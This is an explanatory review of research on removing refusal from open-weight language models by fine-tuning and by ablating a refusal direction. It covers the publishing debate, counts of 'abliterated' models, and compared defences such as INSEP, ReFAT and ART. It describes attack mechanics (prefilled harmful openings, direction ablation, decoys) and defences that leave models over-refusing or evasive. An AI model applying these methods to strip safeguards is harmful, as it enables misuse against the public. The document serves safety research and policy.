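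Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. They describe a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students, trusts the original developer's safety training, and doesn't notice that the fine-tuning has undone some of it.

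Later studies confirm the effect in newer models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on the math word problems of GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though again less than harmful training did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that process speech and sound. Training them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from below 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% was the worst case and came from recordings the researchers had selected with a filter, so a company using its own recordings might see a much smaller change.

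The audio study also found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the models able to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a related explanation. It argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes requests to refusals, and that this explains why safety is easily lost and can be readily recovered.

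If that is right, a repair along the refusal direction makes most sense when a model has lost its refusals by accident. The company that fine-tuned the tutor wants the tutor's refusals back and has no reason to erase the repair, and a provider that runs a fine-tuning service could repair each customer's model before making it available. But if the next round of fine-tuning undoes the repair, someone would have to test and reapply it each time, so a more durable method would help even when nobody is attacking the model.

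### The dispute over publishing

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 preview, Arditi and his collaborators argued that publishing a new way to remove safeguards added no new risk. Others had already shown that fine-tuning removes refusal cheaply, and every chat model in the study had a public base model without safety training. They also thought that more evidence of how brittle the safeguards were would help people decide whether to release more powerful models openly.

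The point about base models is weaker than it looks, because they aren't much use as assistants until someone fine-tunes them to follow instructions, and some refuse many harmful requests even before that training. Ablation gives people a finished chat model that no longer refuses.

One reader of the preview doubted that the method was useful. Others replied that fine-tuning can be troublesome and expensive, and that people had welcomed an ablated Llama 3 as new and effective, which they would not have done if they already had better methods. These commenters were defending the research, but their point also counts against the claim that publishing it added no risk. If the method was faster or easier than the alternatives, it also made safeguards easier to remove.

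Another commenter objected to treating refusal as a safety property, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned and that one that declines is following its developer's censorship policy. One of the researchers agreed that much corporate censorship was pointless, but said refusal would matter for preventing misuse once models could help terrorists make better biological weapons. He expected companies to offer such models through their own servers, where refusals that resist jailbreaks would be worth having. Another reader said refusal can also protect users, who would want a model browsing the web to decline if a page contained instructions to send their private data to a stranger.

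Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote that he had underestimated demand for altered models. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had "abliterated" in their names, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. He had assumed that anyone who seriously wanted an altered model would fine-tune one, and that only one person would need to do so, since an open model only needs to be altered once. He attributed the popularity of abliterated models to ablation being easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and to the libraries and tutorials that other people wrote for it.

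Nanda still thinks altered models would have been available either way and that the paper had little effect on misuse. He guesses that its influence on research matters more. He hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, and thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether anything changed as a result.

### How many altered models are in circulation

More careful counts partly support both sides of that assessment. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The practice therefore began about a year before the preview appeared, as one would expect if people were already uncensoring models by fine-tuning.

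The most recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. It counted 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
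| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Merges of altered models with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

The figure of 12,360 overstates the number of distinct models, because about two thirds of the repositories are copies in formats that run on ordinary computers. It also includes models made with any method of removing safeguards, so it doesn't measure the effect of ablation alone. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's classifications against human judgements, and it could not identify the method used for 21% of the originals. Its search would also have missed models on other sites and in private collections.

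The timing suggests that convenience mattered more than publication. From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. In November 2025 a tool that automates ablation became popular, and over the next four and a half months the rate was about 338 a month. The tool accounted for more than half of the new models, though it may not have caused the whole increase, because the supply of open models was also growing. But the sharp rise came 19 months after the preview, which fits Nanda's remark about libraries and tutorials better than the idea that the finding itself caused it.

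Altered models are also hard to withdraw. Other people repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The company concludes that removing an original hardly reduces the supply. It concludes that action against the few large redistributors would have more effect, although copies they had already supplied would remain.

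Availability doesn't show how much harm the models do. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use altered models, and classified 25% of them as built for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, and the largest group was general-purpose chatbots. Some altered models also still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

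### What this means for open weights

Policy on open models depends on how much harm they add, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that open models should be compared with what people could already do using closed models or older technology such as search engines, and found that most existing studies had not made this comparison. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, reached a similar position, finding too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

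On this view, removable refusals matter only if the model can provide dangerous information that is hard to get elsewhere. One could reasonably doubt that Llama 2 could, and Lermen and colleagues described the potential for misusing the models of their time as limited. That doubt has become harder to sustain as open models have improved.

Adam Hadley, head of Tech Against Terrorism, reports a first attempt to measure what models add to public information in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal. His organization put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open, and compared the answers with what a person could find by searching the web for a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Two of the open models were altered versions that other people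 had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot is small, and Hadley's own organization designed and graded it. It sent each request once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so he treats the figures as lower limits. It doesn't isolate the risk from removing refusals, because many unaltered models complied too. Telling a model that a request was for research, without otherwise changing the request, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe it was, and Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon 3 ranked safest. Any estimate of the marginal risk would have to subtract what a person could get by telling an unaltered model a plausible story, which for some requests would be a lot.

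It also matters how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap is wide, someone with an altered open model may do no better than someone who finds a jailbreak for a stronger closed one. Hadley describes a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave models a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights later that month, got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

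Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run at home. Hadley considers this a logistical barrier that would disappear once someone offered an altered version as an online service from a country with lax rules. It is not publicly known how hard it would be to remove refusal from the newest models of this size, although researchers have reported ablation experiments on Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters.

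Open models let hospitals, governments and companies run capable systems on their own machines under their own laws. Hadley calls these models among the most valuable developments in the field, and he doesn't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. He asks developers to try removing the refusals from their own models before release and to publish the results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. He knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test.

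A White House order of June 2026 told US agencies to set up voluntary reviews of models before release, and to use the models' cyber capabilities to identify which ones need closer attention. For an open model, these reviews would be more informative if the reviewers also tested a version with its refusals removed, because anyone could soon be running that version. Hadley also wants companies that run models for others to check customers who use altered models at scale. These checks would miss people who run models on their own hardware, but few individuals own the equipment that the largest models need.

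## Can training make refusal hard to remove?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but not to keep refusing after someone has edited its activations or weights. Since 2024, several groups have tried to train for this too. They can't stop anyone from editing a downloaded model, so they try to make the edit either fail or damage the model so badly that nobody would want to use it.

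### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal may be so easy to remove because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

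They then gave the base models the same instructions, but started each reply with a refusal phrase and let the model continue. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma base model. These models had no safety training, but text that opens this way usually goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the probability of a few opening words.

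To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat and base models at each token of a harmful answer. They used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities differed. The difference was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so the chat models predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base models did.

The probability of a harmful reply is a product of two factors:

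P(reply) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a chat model gives the first token of a harmful reply a probability of 0.001, and the rest a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The whole reply has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe, but the probability rises to 0.9 if something other than the model supplies the first token. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

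The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful reply. Annotators don't write examples in which a reply starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one. Training that mostly affects the first few tokens may also explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

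Shallow alignment might also explain why ablation works. Arditi and colleagues computed their direction at the template tokens just before the reply, where the model's activations determine whether it begins with "Sorry" or "Sure". If that opening determines the rest of the reply, changing the signal at this point is enough to prevent refusal. This is an inference, because the experiments on shallow alignment did not include ablation.

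### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal by further training Llama 2 7B on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training replies refused from the start, and the other half began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful reply.

| How the attempt got past refusal | Original model | After recovery training |
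|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens of the reply supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Sampling replies under varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training only slightly reduced general quality. Judges preferred the original model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning still undid the retrained model's refusals, although less completely in several cases.

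"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes a fine-tuning objective that penalizes changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its reply. Training on harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful replies to 4.6% with this objective and to 88.9% with the ordinary one. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could adopt the new objective because it chooses the objective, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

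Two later papers support the idea that training can make refusal extend further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and compared them with models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with DPO.

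*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm gets stronger as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is hard to read from the reply's own tokens, but it becomes clear if one inserts the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. So a model partway through a harmful reply can represent it as harmful and still continue, which fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately.

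### Longer refusals

Short, formulaic refusals might leave a concentrated signal in the activations, while longer, more varied ones might spread it out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tested this by having GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined data.

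They then computed candidate refusal directions at many layers and token positions in each model, and ablated the candidate that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of the replies coherent. All figures in the table are percentages, and the refusal rates come from 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusal training | Refused, before → after ablation | Coherent replies after ablation | MMLU, before → after |
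|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Longer refusals | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Longer refusals | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Longer refusals | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

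Ablation lowered the refusal rate by about 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by at most 9 in the defended models. It also did more damage to the defended models, lowering MMLU scores by about 5 points in two of them. That damage helps the defender because it makes the altered model less useful.

Some of the refusals that remained after ablation may just be garbled replies, because the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply is usually safe. After ablation, 10.9% of the defended Llama 2 model's replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of these as refusals, the model still refused coherently in about 82% of cases, four times as often as the ordinary model, so incoherence can account for only a small part of the effect.

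It is less certain why the defence works. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and argue that the defence works by preserving it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation shrank the distance by 38% in the ordinary model and by 13% in the defended one. But in Llama 2 7B, the distance after ablation was larger in the ordinary model (83) than in the defended one (61), and the ordinary model still refused only a fifth of harmful requests. Another possibility is that the defence works by delaying the refusal. The defended models open with an overview of the topic and refuse a few sentences later, when a direction computed from the end of the prompt may matter less.

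### Refusing with the direction removed

A more direct approach is to remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first found that four kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B all moved activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. They reasoned that a model trained to withstand ablation might withstand jailbreaks too.

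ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction shifts as the weights change. On some harmful requests, it removes the direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. On harmless requests, it leaves the activations unchanged and trains the model to answer.

The model in the earlier example refuses when two components add up to more than 4. Ablating the first component of (3, 3) lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the model answers. Training with the first component missing could teach the model to count the second one twice. The total would then be 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, and the model would refuse.

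The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after ablation. The middle column is for the control models, which Yu and colleagues trained on the same refusals without removing anything.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

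In Llama 3 and Mistral, most of the gain came from removing the direction during training. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training accounted for about two thirds of the gain. MMLU scores moved by less than a point. Adversarial suffixes also succeeded less often, on 13.3% of requests instead of 27.1% in Llama 3 and on 11.6% instead of 61.4% in Gemma. The suffixes that still worked on Llama 3 often pushed the reply into another language or slang, which Yu and colleagues attribute to computing the direction from plain English instructions.

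After ablation, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 tended to begin its replies cheerfully and cooperatively, then refuse. Its refusals no longer depended on the opening words, which is the kind of depth Qi and colleagues had called for.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) proposes a related method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART ablates a copy of the model and penalizes the copy for predicting harmful text accurately, while keeping the unaltered model accurate on harmless text. Unlike ReFAT, which is meant to make the ablated model refuse, ART is meant to make it bad at producing harmful answers, so it can succeed without producing a refusal.

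They developed ART after finding that five existing defences against harmful fine-tuning left Llama 3.1 8B open to ablation. All five made fine-tuning less successful, by up to 26%. ART reduced the success of ablation by 34% but did not change that of fine-tuning. Combining ART with the most effective of the five protected against both attacks, though fine-tuning still succeeded on 43.0% of requests and ablation on 67.0%.

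### Decoys and aliases

Other defences leave refusal as it is and try to mislead anyone searching for the direction. Brugere and colleagues describe two from 2026. Truong's method, AMRA, replaces the activations that signal refusal with random stand-ins, called aliases, and adjusts the later layers to read the aliases. A method by Muhamed, Diab and Smith adds a strong decoy signal to the model's MLP neurons, so that a search for the refusal direction finds the decoy and ablation removes the decoy instead.

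Suppose harmful requests raise the real refusal component by 7, and a decoy adds 24 along a second axis at the place where someone measures the direction. The difference in means is (7, 24), with length 25, so the direction is (0.28, 0.96). If the decoy is absent where later layers read the refusal component, a harmful request has the activation (7, 0) there. Ablating the measured direction leaves (6.45, −1.88), so 92% of the refusal component remains.

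A decoy has to mislead every later search as well as the first, because someone who sees the model still refusing can compute another direction. Brugere and colleagues tested AMRA but not the decoy method, which came out after they had run their experiments.

### Making the two kinds of request overlap

Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, targets the measurement that ablation depends on. The difference in means is useful only if harmful and harmless requests project differently onto it, so INSEP trains the model until the two sets of projections overlap. It measures the gap with a separability score:

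d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto the refusal direction, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances around those averages. If the averages are 11 and 1 and both variances are 4, d is 100 / 8 = 12.5, and the two groups hardly overlap. If training moves the harmful average to 3, d falls to 4 / 8 = 0.5, and many harmful prompts have projections no larger than those of harmless ones. Shrinking all activations equally wouldn't lower d, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

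If training erased every difference between harmful and harmless requests, the model could no longer refuse one kind and answer the other. INSEP therefore also trains the model to reproduce the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and to refuse even when its reply already begins as if agreeing. At each step, it trains on the harmful and harmless prompts in the batch that are easiest to tell apart.

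Before training, projecting Llama 3.2 1B's activations onto the difference in means separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. After training, the AUC was 0.488, no better than guessing. However, a direction that also accounts for how the activations spread still separated the requests, with an AUC of 0.999.

That other direction could be a new target for ablation, so the researchers also removed it. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for harmful compliance. In the undefended model, removing this direction raised the score to 0.40, and removing the difference in means raised it to 0.54. In the defended model, the same removals gave scores of only 0.036 and 0.032. Brugere and colleagues point out that the other direction already separates the requests at the first layer, before any refusal processing, so it probably reflects what the prompt is about rather than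 whether the model will refuse. If so, a developer could still use the activations to detect harmful requests in a model protected this way.

### Why one test is not enough

All of these defences did well in their inventors' own tests. But according to Brugere and colleagues, each earlier defence had been tested against at most one ablation attack, compared with at most four other defences, and tried on at most five models. They compared seven defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five ways of getting past refusal. The first removes a single direction, the second sets the component along that direction to its average on harmless prompts, and the third removes several local directions. The fourth searches automatically for the ablation that removes the most refusal. The fifth leaves the weights unchanged and skips the refusal by starting the model's reply for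 it.

How well a training method seems to protect refusal can depend on the test. Latent adversarial training, one of the seven, trains a model while disturbing its activations in the most damaging way available. Its average harm score was only 0.043 when the researchers set the refusal component to its average on harmless prompts, but it was 0.436 when they removed the direction entirely and 0.506 under the automatic search.

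This happens because a defence trains the model against one estimate of the refusal direction, and anyone with the weights can compute a different one. They can use different prompts, layers or token positions, or remove several directions at once. In the two-component example, the retrained model still refuses without its first component because it relies more on the second, so removing both stops it from refusing. This is a practical problem because there is evidence that many models have several refusal directions.

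INSEP also protects less well when the ablation can use token positions it wasn't trained on. Its standard version trains only on activations at the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let the ablation use any of the last five tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, the worst harm score rose to 0.328. Training on all five positions lowered it to 0.133, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model.

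### When a bad answer looks safe

A classifier that checks whether a reply complied with a harmful request gives a low harm score to any reply that doesn't, including gibberish and changes of subject. A defence can therefore score well by breaking the model. Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of only 0.003 after latent adversarial training, but it also refused about 87% of harmless requests that sounded risky.

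ART had a different problem. The ART version of Llama 3.2 1B neither refused nor helped in 163 of its replies to 500 harmful prompts. When asked about breaking into a company's network, for example, it said it wasn't sure what the user wanted. It also evaded harmless questions, including one about writing a controversial blog headline. When the researchers sent a follow-up message after each of the 163 evasions, the model never gave a harmful answer. It seems to have lost some of its ability to answer, which is roughly what ART's objective rewards on harmful text.

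Methods of counting refusals also produce errors. A search for stock phrases found 8 refusals among those 500 replies, while a language model acting as judge found 186, mostly because it counted evasions. The judge marked 37 of INSEP's replies as refusals, but the researchers read them by hand and classified them as harmful answers. In one, the model warned about the consequences and then gave advice on stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations.

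To account for broken models, Brugere and colleagues combined harm with four other measures:

score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality × MMLU retained

The lowest quality is the smallest of three shares, which are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that address the question and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Using the minimum stops a model from making up for incoherent replies by refusing few harmless requests. MMLU retained is the fraction of the original model's score that the defended model keeps, capped at 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP had an average harm of 0.075, a lowest quality of 0.936 and no loss on MMLU, so its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87.

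### The comparison of seven defences

The table gives averages over the eight models (seven for AMRA), except in the quality column, which gives the lowest quality on any model. Representation rerouting trains a model to divert its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Harm, average over attacks | Lowest quality on any model | Score, average over attacks | Score, strongest attack |
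|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.621 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.671 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.132 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.103 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.897 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.928 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the lowest average harm and the highest score. Its score also fell by the smallest proportion, about 7%, when the researchers counted only the strongest attack on each model. AMRA had the second-lowest harm but scored lower than using no defence, because it badly damaged several models. With AMRA, only 17% of Gemma 2 2B's replies addressed the question.

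In ReFAT's original evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that it cut the success of ablation by about three quarters or more in every model. But in Brugere and colleagues' tests, the ReFAT models gave more harmful replies on average than the undefended ones. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, and Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose the layer that worked best against each model. Any of these differences could have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Tuning the training settings on Qwen2.5 7B raised ReFAT's score from 0.29 to 0.40, still below the undefended model's 0.50 in the same test.

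There is reason for some caution about the ranking, because Brugere and colleagues designed both the winning method and the test. INSEP trains directly against replies that start as if the model had agreed, and one of the five attacks uses such replies. Leaving that attack out barely changed the result, with INSEP at 0.789 and ART next at 0.540. The ranking also used the rival methods' published settings, and tuning improved several of them a great deal. On Qwen2.5 7B, tuning raised representation rerouting from 0.459 to 0.763, but the best tuned version of INSEP reached 0.949.

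The directions used in the attacks also came from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. When the researchers used unrelated prompts on one model, the harm score stayed at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. They did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models. That is probably the most important missing test, because such a search looks for any direction that changes the replies, whether or not harmful and harmless requests differ on average.

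They also left harmful fine-tuning out of the main comparison, arguing that it is a separate threat and does not distinguish between the defences. In a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, after a short run of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727, the model trained with INSEP had 0.717, and models with the other defences had between 0.705 and 0.790. INSEP therefore makes one easy method of removing refusal much less effective, but the same person can still remove it by fine-tuning, which takes somewhat more effort.

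### Safety in the pretraining text

The defences above all modify a finished chat model. Safety pretraining instead changes the text a model first learns from, in the hope that safety becomes part of many features rather than a single refusal signal. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested how well the resulting safety behaviour survives ablation, using a published series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in their pretraining text.

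One model in the series trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. For others, the researchers added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary accounts, tags marking harmful text, or dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The last model's training combined all of these. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation, and GPT-5 judged which replies were refusals.

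The model trained with the full combination lost the fewest refusals after ablation. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text also helped. The model trained on rewritten text with neither addition refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but answered many of them afterwards, so how often a model refuses doesn't show how well its refusals withstand ablation. The models trained on unfiltered text or on safe text alone also lost refusals.

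The evidence is thin because the experiment used one small model design and only 50 harmful prompts, which gives each rate a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The ablation may also have been weak, since it had no effect on Qwen3 14B, while the strongest attack in Brugere and colleagues' comparison produced a harm score above 0.9 on the same undefended model.

The way Agnihotri and colleagues chose the direction might explain this. They describe subtracting each group's own average from its activations and then taking the direction along which the remaining activations vary most. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (5, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The groups differ only along the first axis. Subtracting each group's average leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1) for both, so the procedure picks the second axis, along which the groups don't differ.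 Ablation did remove many refusals in other models, so the code may differ from the description, or the direction may have captured refusal in some other way. A model that kept refusing after this procedure might still stop refusing if the difference in means were ablated instead.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering is meant to leave a model with less harmful knowledge to share if it agrees to a request. Counting refusals doesn't measure that, so the poor result for the model trained only on safe text does not count against filtering itself. Kuo, Yadav and Smith make a related point, concluding that defences that suppress harmful replies without removing the underlying knowledge will remain open to simple attacks.

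*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explores leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Ablation and a few steps of fine-tuning work quickly because they release something the model has already learned. If the model never learned how to produce a particular toxin, removing its refusal direction produces a poor guess. Someone who wants a useful answer has to find the missing material and train the model on it. That takes more expertise than removing refusal, and it may be impossible for people who need the model because they lack that material.

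Filtering can't always replace refusal. It suits specialized facts that developers can identify and few users need, but some biology that would help a poisoner may also be useful to a doctor. It is much less useful against fraud or harassment, which depend on ordinary skills such as persuasive writing. A filtered model may also be able to use a dangerous document that a user pastes into the conversation. Testing a filtered model requires removing its refusals and measuring what it can then do, because a model that complies with every request but has no dangerous knowledge would fail every test in the comparison above that only checks compliance.
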